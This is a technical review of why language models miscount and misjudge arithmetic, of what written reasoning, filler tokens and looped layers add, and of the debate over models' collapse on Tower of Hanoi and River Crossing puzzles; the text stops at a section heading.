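Models can miscount lists for reasons that have little to do with tokens. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted random strings more accurately than the comparison items, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although each random string took about four times as many tokens. The random strings were also more distinctive, which may have made them easier to count. In another test, a Qwen model answered "12" for 85% of lists with 11 items, and it generally favoured even answers when the true number was odd. This preference is hard to explain as a problem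 with reading the input.

A correct count doesn't prove that the model counted. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), by November 2025 leading models could correctly say how many r's are in "strawberry" when asked directly, but they still made mistakes on slight variations of the question. Google's Gemini failed a version that misspelled the word with an extra r and added a distracting parenthesis. There were also signs that developers had trained models on the original question. Memorising the answer "three" would explain why models got the original right and the variations wrong.

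### Calculators and code

A model can avoid most of these difficulties by using a tool to do the arithmetic. The harness gives the model a list of available tools and instructions for calling them. To multiply 47 by 86, the model writes a request in the required format, the harness runs the calculator and inserts 4,042 into the text, and the model continues from there. If the tool is a code interpreter, the request is a short program.

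Early systems of this kind, from 2023, include Toolformer, which let a model call tools on its own, and PAL (program-aided language models). *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) cites experiments by Yang and colleagues (2024) in which models did consistently better at arithmetic problems when they wrote a program for a computer to run than when they wrote out the steps and calculated the answer themselves. The gain came from dividing the work between the model, which still had to turn the problem into a program, and the computer, which did the calculation.

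Suppose a school needs 1,000 pens and a shop sells them in boxes of 48. The model has to recognise that the problem calls for division, divide 1,000 by 48 rather than the reverse, and round 20.83 up to 21 boxes. A calculator does none of this, and it won't detect that the numbers were entered in the wrong order. McLeish and colleagues cite evidence that models with code interpreters still make mistakes on problems that need a multi-step procedure.

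Kreitner and colleagues call tools and long written reasoning "merely crutches". Relying on a calculator is less efficient because the model has to identify each calculation, write the request and wait for the result, and it can't use the intermediate numbers within a single forward pass. For diagnosis, the main limitation is that success with a calculator shows that the model set up the problem correctly but is little evidence of whether it can multiply.

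### How models add, and why multiplication is harder

The evidence so far mostly suggests that models can calculate but have poor access to the digits. Research on their internals partly supports this. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring, and add by combining the helices of the two numbers. They checked this by altering the representation and observing the effect on the answer.

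The circular part works like a clock. On a dial with ten marks, 7 sits at 252 degrees and 5 at 180. Together these make 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72, and 72 degrees is the mark for 2, the last digit of 12. In mathematical notation, if E(x) = e^(2πix/10) is the position of x on the dial, then

E(x + y) = E(x) · E(y)

Kreitner and colleagues prove that multiplication has no such shortcut. A network that stores numbers as angles has to recover the digits, multiply them in pairs, carry, and convert the result back into angles. This may help explain why models have been so much better at addition than at multiplication.

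Addition also goes wrong inside the model. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that a model estimates, with random noise, how much the columns to the right contribute, and then rounds down to get the carry. In 347 + 652, the tens and units contribute 9/10 + 9/100 = 0.99 to the hundreds column. The correct carry is 0, but a small upward error makes it 1, and the answer becomes 1,099 instead of 999. The same error would not change the carry if the contribution were 0.5.

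*AI-rithmetic* found carry errors in leading models. Together with shifted numbers, they accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carry errors were largely consistent with a fixed chance p of going wrong at each close call, which gives a sum with n close calls a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of being right. If p is 1%, a model gets 82% of sums with 20 close calls right but only 37% of those with 100. A model can therefore have a method for adding and still score low on very long sums because the method isn't perfectly reliable, though this is still a fault in the calculation rather than the input.

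Models without tools often give nearly correct answers to multiplication problems. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models. Qwen3.5-2B solved 56.4%, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random errors. The model therefore seems to have tracked the answer's rough size, and whether a digit was odd or even, more reliably than the exact digits. The similarly sized Llama and Gemma models didn't show the odd-even pattern, and an explanation based on noisy carrying fitted Qwen's errors badly.

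### A network that had not learned to multiply

Long multiplication combines many pairs of digits. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. Each digit cₖ of the answer and each carry rₖ then follow from

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all pairs with i + j = k

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

For 47 × 86, the units give 7 × 6 = 42, so the last digit is 2 and 4 carries over. The tens give 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 84, so the next digit is 4 and 8 carries over. The hundreds give 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, so the answer is 4,042. With two four-digit numbers, a middle digit can depend on four products and on a carry that depends on all the earlier carries.

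Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 multiplication problems. After ordinary training on questions and answers, it got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the whole products. It had learned the digits at both ends of each product but not the middle ones. A twelve-layer network did no better.

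They then trained the small network on examples that included the intermediate steps, and removed a few more steps in each round until only the question and answer remained. It solved all the test problems without writing out any steps. In a third version, they kept the ordinary examples but also trained the network to predict the running sum, sₖ + rₖ₋₁, for each digit. That network scored 99%.

All three versions had the same workspace at test time, so a lack of workspace can't explain why the first one failed. Probes recovered the running sum much more accurately from the network trained on disappearing steps than from the one with ordinary training. The failing network lacked the competence, though its architecture could have supported it. But these were tiny networks trained on one task at one length, so the result shows how ordinary training can fail but doesn't prove that large models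 fail for the same reason.

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning to connect distant digits. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replies that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a line. Wei laid out binary multiplication on a grid, where each step involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, then multiplied 4,096-digit binary numbers without error in the test.

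However, the grid gives the network a lot of help. It supplies the products of all pairs of digits from the start, and the training showed the network the correct next state at each step. Transformers given the same grid learned the single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them on longer numbers. So the layout removed the distance between digits but did not give transformers a reliable way to apply the rule.

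### Explaining a method without being able to use it

Zhang claims more broadly that language models can explain procedures they can't reliably carry out. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained how to compare decimals but said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Zhang attributes this to separate pathways for describing and executing a procedure, and argues that more scale, more data or better prompting will not connect them. The analysis covers models without tools or explicit reasoning steps.

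The obvious test is to let the model write out its working, its equivalent of using pen and paper. Kreitner and colleagues asked GPT-5 to solve a set of multiplications without tools. It got 14.2% right with minimal reasoning, writing about 21 tokens per problem, and 97.8% right with maximal reasoning, writing about 8,700. They couldn't rule out a hidden calculator in the commercial models, but DeepSeek v3.1, whose weights are public, also improved, from 20.2% to 63.6%.

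If GPT-5 could describe multiplication but not do it, thousands of tokens of working should not have helped this much, so most of its failures at the minimal setting seem to come from a lack of space to work in. Extra space didn't help every model equally, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote almost 12,000 tokens per problem and still got only 42.2% right.

Comparing 9.11 with 9.9 takes hardly any workspace, so interference is a better explanation for that failure, because 9.11 is also a date and a software version. When Zhang asked an older Llama model to continue "9.11 is a", it produced words such as "day" and "remembrance", while "9.9 is a" led to "number" and "decimal". Claude Sonnet 4 got the same comparison right when using it as an example in its explanation, so it could carry out the procedure at least in that setting.

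Zhang also argues that the layers of a transformer cannot multiply exactly and must store memorised results instead. But the network that Bai and colleagues trained on gradually disappearing steps had seen only 80,800 of the 81 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers, far too few for it to have memorised the answers. Zhang's reply to McLeish and colleagues, that a network trained only on arithmetic never learns that 9.11 can be a date, would apply here too. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument from what transformers can do to what general training usually teaches them.

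### Counting through a shuffled alphabet

Counting also matters in the dispute over letter analogies. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, and Webb's group objected that this made the puzzle a counting test. Suppose the new alphabet begins r, k, d, u, f, p. If "r k d" becomes "r k f", the last letter has moved two places, so "k d u" should become "k d p". Someone may see that the last letter moves by two and still miscount when looking for the letter two places after u.

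Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand such as counting is a separate obstacle if the failure arises in parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds. Applying this criterion requires knowing how the model solves the ordinary version of the task. If it finds the letter two after C by recalling a familiar sequence, counting is an additional demand, as Webb's group says. But its success would then also depend on having memorized the usual alphabet, which is close to what Lewis and Mitchell suspected.

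A simpler experiment would be to number the letters in the prompt. If scores on the shuffled puzzles recovered, that would show that counting had been the obstacle. If they stayed low, that would support Lewis and Mitchell's interpretation, although the model might still have trouble using the numbers.

### What the repairs left behind

Adding commas to the numbers removed the errors caused by misaligned tokens. In Singh and Strouse's larger set of 1,300 additions, GPT-3.5 still got 25 wrong with commas, and 24 of those were off by one, usually at the end of a token. Letting GPT-5 reason longer removed most of its multiplication errors, but even at the maximal setting it got only 46.8% of powers and roots right. A calculator would have removed those errors too, but not mistakes in setting up the problem. None of these fixes would have taught Bai and colleagues' first network to multiply in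 a single pass per digit, which required different training.

Without tools, models are still limited mainly by the amount of calculation. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) presented the same problems as text, images and audio, and found that accuracy depended strongly on the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. By that measure, 4,321 × 3,587 is four times as much work as 4,000 × 3,000. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models stayed above 50% up to eight-digit multiplication, smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits, and all failed at fifteen. GPT-5's 97.8% was measured on a mixture of shorter and longer numbers, with answers rounded to 15 significant digits.

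Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often call a tool for larger calculations, so most users now see these failures less often than researchers who test the models without tools.

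## Does writing out the steps add ability, or only room to use it?

GPT-5's multiplication score rose from 14.2% to 97.8% when Kreitner's group let it write out its working. GPT-5 may already have been able to multiply and only needed room to work, or writing out the steps may have been part of the computation, in which case GPT-5 is a weaker system without it. Part of the answer is mathematical, because a transformer's design limits how much it can compute before producing a token.

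### What one forward pass allows

In a forward pass, a transformer processes the text through its layers in order, with each layer working on the previous layer's output. Within a layer, the network does an enormous number of calculations in parallel, with a set for every token. But a calculation that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers, which developers fix before training, limits how many steps can follow one another. A longer prompt adds calculations within each layer but doesn't add layers.

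Writing a token gets around the cap. The token comes out of the top layer and goes back in at the bottom for the next pass, so a result it records can go through all the layers again. In a model with 50 layers, the 200th written token can depend on a chain of 10,000 layer computations. But only what the token records is passed back this way. If the model writes "carry 3", the next pass can start from the carry, whereas a full stop gives it nothing new to start from.

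Suppose someone shuffles five cups a hundred times, describes each shuffle, and asks where every cup ended up. A person would note the current order and update it after each shuffle. A transformer that has to answer at once would need new layers for each update if it tracked the shuffles one at a time. It needs fewer layers if it combines the shuffles in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, but the number of layers still grows with the number of shuffles.

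### The theorems

Theorists study what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do as the input length, n, grows. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that don't write out steps within a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if a circuit of logic gates can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The circuit can get wider as the input grows, but no faster than some power of n, and its gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs.

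*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes what a transformer gains when the number of written steps grows with the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most L, the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can, which includes tracking the cups |
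| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in time bounded by a power of n |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that so few steps would help solve. The gain comes when the number of steps grows as fast as the input.

Their formal result, for t(n) written steps with t(n) at least n, is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME′(t(n)² + n²)

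CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve in t(n) written steps. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can solve in about t(n) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. CoT(t(n)) contains TIME(t(n)) because a transformer can imitate the machine by writing one token for each of its steps. The machine can also imitate the transformer, but this takes longer because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones.

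Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for circuits:

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

If a circuit with T(n) gates can solve a problem on inputs of length n, so can a transformer that writes out T(n) steps. The transformer's width has to grow only like log n, and it can store each number with a constant number of bits. Each token it writes is the output of one gate. To compute the next gate, it looks up that gate's two inputs among the earlier tokens.

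Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cup problem in its mathematical form, combining rearrangements of five items. Networks that had to answer directly mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions, while networks that wrote down the order after each shuffle solved the task. But the second group also had more to learn from, because it saw the intermediate orders during training. To check whether this explained the difference, Li and colleagues trained a third group to predict the same intermediate orders without being able to feed them back in. That group failed too, so the extra information wasn't enough, and the networks needed to reuse what they had written.

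### What the theorems assume

The limits on a single pass depend on how precisely the network stores numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal allow the number of bits to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Li and colleagues proved a tighter limit for a constant number of bits, under which a transformer without written steps cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. The proof that a single pass cannot solve the cup problem also assumes a standard conjecture, that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹.

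The positive results have their own assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens, and a slightly altered way of rescaling numbers between layers. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. Both proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that extra steps keep helping:

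CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)), for any ε > 0 and any well-behaved r(n) ≥ n

For any limit on the number of steps a transformer may write, some problems become solvable only when the limit is raised slightly. For example, raising the limit from n to n^1.1 steps, where n is the input length in tokens, takes it from about 1,000 steps to about 2,000 for a 1,000-token input. The proof relies on an established theorem about computing time, not a conjecture, but it still assumes idealised attention.

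All these results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they are limited evidence about any particular test. Combining a thousand shuffles in pairs takes only ten rounds, and a large model has enough layers for that. If such a model loses track after five shuffles, a lack of layers is probably not the reason.

### Counting the steps in a multiplication

Multiplying 347 by 286 on paper takes nine single-digit products, which go into five columns. A computer with enough parallel capacity could do many of these calculations at once, so the table groups them by when their inputs become available.

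| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All nine products | 42; 56 and 24; 14, 32 and 18; 8 and 24; 6 |
| 2 | Add up each column | 42, 80, 64, 32, 6 |
| 3 | Tens: 80 + 4 carried from 42 | 84, so write 4 and carry 8 |
| 4 | Hundreds: 64 + 8 | 72, so write 2 and carry 7 |
| 5 | Thousands: 32 + 7 | 39, so write 9 and carry 3 |
| 6 | Ten-thousands: 6 + 3 | 9 |

With the 2 from the units, the answer is 99,242. If each column sum counts as one operation, the calculation takes 16 operations, but only six have to be done in sequence. Multiplying two d-digit numbers this way takes d² products and 2d dependent steps, so two 20-digit numbers take 400 products and a chain of 40 steps, almost all of them carries.

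When a calculation is done from right to left with carries, the leading digit is settled last, but models write it first. A model that answers immediately therefore has to work out every carry in the forward pass that produces the first token of the answer. If it writes out the steps from right to left first, it gets at least one pass for each carry.

But multiplication doesn't require the chain of carries that the school method uses. A circuit can work out the carry into a column by examining all the columns to its right at once. Li and colleagues cite a proof that multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theory doesn't rule out a transformer that multiplies numbers of any length in one pass. This fits the experiment by Bai and colleagues, whose small network learned four-digit multiplication without writing any steps once they had trained it to predict the running sums. The same kind of training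 failed on the cups. Written steps can therefore be necessary for one problem but not another, even when both look like long chains.

### From training to a single sentence

The first experiments with written steps left open whether the models already had the ability. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) argued that models were bad at long addition partly because they had to do it in one forward pass, which gives a hard problem no more computation than an easy one. They fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits. Some models saw only questions and answers, while others also saw a "scratchpad" showing each column and its carry. On numbers of nine and ten digits, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models did better than smaller ones when they had a scratchpad.

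The scratchpad examples taught the models long addition and also gave them room to do it, so this result can't show which of the two helped. In a part of the study that comes closer to separating them, Nye and colleagues asked a 137-billion-parameter model to evaluate polynomials, with four worked examples in the prompt and no further training. It got 8.8% right when answering directly and 20.1% when it wrote out each term. A smaller model, after fine-tuning, got 31.8% and 50.7%, respectively.

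Using a scratchpad could also make models less accurate. Models have to learn to trace a program line by line, and when they had only 374 short Python problems to learn from, those that wrote traces predicted a program's output correctly 5% of the time, compared with 10% for those that answered directly.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved word problems in the prompt, with the reasoning written out, and did no further training. The largest model they used was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, according to a comparison by Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*.

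Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the prompt mattered. Having the model write a row of dots in place of the steps did no better than a direct answer. Giving the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, which suggests that the examples weren't just reminding the model of relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped with simple problems but not much with GSM8K, where the hard part was turning the story into an equation.

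Worked examples still give a model some information about how to proceed. Kojima and colleagues removed them and added one sentence, "Let's think step by step." The sentence raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. It made little difference on two sets of easier problems that didn't need several steps.

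That sentence contains no arithmetic, so a model that solves four times as many problems after reading it must already have had the method in its weights. A model that improves after 100,000 solved additions, by contrast, may have learned the method from them. By this report's definitions, the low scores on direct answers were failures of performance. Wei and colleagues similarly called standard prompting only a "lower bound" on what models can do.

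Kojima and colleagues also asked the model to follow three objects through a series of swaps. It scored 31.3% when answering directly, about as well as guessing, and 52.4% with the extra sentence. No theorem shows that a transformer can't follow three objects through a few swaps in a single pass. The written steps made up for something this model had not learned to do in one pass, though other models might learn it.

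In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, prompting models to write out the steps helped only those with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models had just as much room to write, but they produced fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. This shows that a model can have room to write out steps without being able to write useful ones. The 100-billion threshold applied to the models of 2022, and developers have since trained far smaller ones to write useful steps.

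People can also fail to find the right prompt. Two members of the team failed to write examples that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. A third wrote examples that got it to reverse the lists perfectly. Without the third, the team might well have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

### Room without steps

The row of dots is a control because it gives a model more forward passes without letting it record anything. It made no difference in 2022, but more recent models do benefit. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave models 907 fairly easy competition math problems and made them answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right. It got 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, and stating the problem five times had the same effect.

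A reader of the post suggested that the longer prompt might just make the model expect that it should get the answer right. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that filler would follow and then leaving it out. The model scored 45.8%, so the gain came from the tokens themselves. Older models such as GPT-4 showed no measurable gain from filler. On generated arithmetic problems, filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repeating the problem instead raised it to 68.3%.

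Filler helps much less than written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could reason in writing, and filler closed only about an eighth of the gap to that score. Filler allows more computation within each layer but, as Greenblatt notes, cannot overcome the limit on the number of layers.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens inside two open models at the filler tokens. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%, and they could read the intermediate values from the network's internal numbers at those positions. When they replaced these numbers with ones from a different problem, the answer changed in about 35% of cases, so the model was using them. The values appeared in the same order of layers as without filler. With written steps, each value instead appeared just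 before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues say the filler computation resembles a single pass spread over more positions, but they base this on a visual comparison for one task.

One question asked for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. When DeepSeek V3 got questions of this kind wrong, it had usually recalled both numbers but failed to add them, since both were present inside the network and their sum was missing.

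Extra room doesn't help with every task. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), no type of filler improved a large Qwen model's score on an arithmetic task, though every type improved its score at counting variables. On multiplication, filler made of words such as animal names drove the score to almost zero, which looks more like interference than a lack of space.

### How much a model can do unaided

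In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 study by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and several partners, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tracked this ability over time. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, without a chain of thought on 43 benchmarks. For each model they estimated a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at it half the time. The people could use a calculator, pen and paper.

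GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled every 373 days, by an estimate with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by how many tokens o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve each question. GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens.

Three minutes is a rough figure. It may be too high because some questions test recall, and a model that remembers an answer gets credit for reasoning it didn't do. Ward and colleagues also give a reason it may be too low: an immediate answer is an unnatural format for a model trained to reason in writing, and better elicitation could raise its score. They had measured human times for only some of the questions and used a Claude model's estimates for many of the rest, though the trend was much the same on the measured questions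 alone.

An earlier study by the evaluation organisation METR found a doubling time of 182 days for tasks where models may write out their steps. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since then to written reasoning. Still, models can now solve some problems in a single pass that once needed written steps. When a model fails without those steps, the failure shows a limit of that model's weights, which its successor may not share.

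### Computing for longer without writing

If models need written steps only because a pass has too few layers, more layers should serve the same purpose. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers: two that take in the text, four that repeat in a loop, and two that produce the output. With 32 rounds of the loop, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers before the model writes anything.

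The number of rounds varied at random during training so that the model would work with any number. It did better on reasoning benchmarks when it had more rounds. Its accuracy levelled off early on questions that needed little reasoning, but kept rising on the word problems in GSM8K. The method does not require specially written reasoning examples, although the training text was weighted heavily towards mathematics and code and included instruction data. The weights were the same however many rounds the model ran, so the benefit of a chain of thought seems to come at least partly from doing more steps in sequence, whether or not anyone can read them.

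Written steps seem hard to replace as training material, though. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that above a billion parameters, earlier methods for reasoning internally did worse than written reasoning in mathematics, and the gap widened as models grew. Their looped model, with 3 billion parameters, came within one point of written reasoning on GSM8K and reasoned in less than half the time. But the method depended on training the model's internal states to match the tokens of correct written solutions. Bai and colleagues similarly trained their network to multiply using written steps that they gradually removed.

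### Whose work the steps are

Room to write is a peripheral, because a blank page does no computation. A model that writes "7 × 6 = 42, carry 4" does that step itself instead of handing it to a calculator, so a correct final answer is evidence that it can multiply. A test that forbids writing measures only what the model can do in a single pass, and in ordinary use nothing stops it from writing.

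On long problems like cup shuffling, comparing the written steps to paper understates what they contribute. If the conjecture about TC⁰ holds, no choice of weights would let a fixed stack of layers track an unlimited number of shuffles, so the model has no hidden ability that writing could reveal. The steps are part of the thinking on these problems, and the ability belongs to the whole process of writing and rereading.

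In both cases the model has to learn from training which steps to write. In 2022 the largest models had learned this from ordinary text and only had to be prompted to do it, while developers now train it directly with reinforcement learning. If a model has this skill and can write out its steps but still fails, a shortage of steps no longer explains the failure, unless the problem takes more writing than fits in the model's output.

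## Do failures on long puzzles show a limit of reasoning or of output?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, collapse in accuracy on puzzles beyond a certain size. In June 2025, researchers argued over whether the models had failed because the solutions were too long for their output limit.

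### Four puzzles and a collapse

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. All the other discs have to move to the spare peg before the largest can move, and then back on top of it afterwards. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

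In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if their own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, a row of red checkers must swap places with a row of blue ones. In Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks in a given order. Shojaee and colleagues could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move.

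Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. They took 25 answers per puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but past a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to solve problems in a general way.

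### Lawsen's reply

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the test. The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution because the boat held only three people, but the grader counted every attempt as a failure. Models also cut long lists short. In one user's replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked four models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, they wrote one with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens.

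An earlier version of the comment made the stronger claim that 64,000 tokens were too few for more than six or seven discs. It assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation to count each move once, at about 10 tokens per move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
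| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

A solution for thirteen discs doesn't fit within the limit. One for twelve is a tight fit, because the prompt also required models to include the complete list of moves in their reasoning, and writing it twice would take about 82,000 tokens. But the limit can't explain failures at eight discs. Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed before nine, and suggests that they stop too soon because they misjudge how much they can write.

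In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer that the errors come too early to be explained by a limit on output. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten discs around move 100 of 1,023. A model that merely stops early leaves a list of moves that is correct up to that point. They dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs and the crossings with six or more pairs, but didn't quite concede that those crossings were impossible. They add that models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where the solution takes only 11 crossings, too few for a shortage of output to matter, and the first error came as early as the fourth crossing.

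The 15-disc program is weaker evidence than it looks. Lawsen acknowledges that he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The program is also a standard exercise for people learning to code, so a model may recall it from training. It shows that the models knew a method for solving the puzzle, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out.

### How small errors add up

Small errors add up over a long puzzle, as carry errors do over a long sum. If a model gets each move right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets T moves in a row right with probability pᵀ.

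| Accuracy per move | 5 discs | 8 discs | 10 discs | 12 discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 1.7% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

A model that is 99% accurate per move would usually solve five discs and rarely eight, even though it does nothing differently on the larger puzzle. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s is

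H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore lets the model finish tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that a model never corrects a mistake. But reasoning models sometimes correct themselves, and a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. A first error around move 40 suggests that about one move in 40 goes wrong. At that rate, Claude would have solved the five-disc puzzle 46% of the time, but it solved it almost every time.

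Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the simple formula fits badly. They used 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. In their account, small inaccuracies in attention add up over the length of the text, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of size c is

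1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r is a noise rate. If r is 1 in 10,000, accuracy is 98% at size 50, 63% at size 100 and 22% at size 200. It stays near 100% for a while and then drops steeply, which is roughly what a collapse looks like on a chart. Raju and Netrapalli offer this as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. Their formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and prompt, and it failed completely on one task, so a good fit elsewhere supports the mechanism without proving it.

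Shojaee and colleagues had tested a related idea by setting DeepSeek R1's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. The model still collapsed on eight-disc puzzles, whereas it had solved 18.2% of them with the usual randomness, so unlucky picks aren't the main cause. But the inaccuracies that Raju and Netrapalli describe arise inside the network before it picks a token, so setting the temperature to zero would not remove them.

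### Shorter answers and solvable crossings

If long output were the obstacle, asking for a few moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving it the current position in each prompt. In ten trials per size, it still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at four discs, often moving discs back and forth within the rules but without making progress.

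River Crossing showed the opposite pattern. On solvable puzzles, the same model took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This has a simple solution, because one pair can stay in the boat and fetch the others a pair at a time, so no actor is ever without their agent. That takes 197 crossings, nearly all of them repetitions of the same two steps. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. It had little trouble with boats for two, although the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs and a boat that size.

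*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) also tested models without making them remember where the discs were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without reasoning, moved one disc at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Their performance collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they got stuck in loops. Each model had only one run, so the exact sizes mean little. Still, if losing track of the discs had been the only problem, the tool should have solved it.

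Together with the early errors, these results are hard to reconcile with Lawsen's conclusion that the failures reflect limits on output. They also suggest that part of the models' success on smaller puzzles came from recitation. As Su and colleagues point out, a model that writes the entire solution can draw on a move list it saw in training, but that list is less useful when the model has to choose each move from the current position.

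### Giving the model the plan

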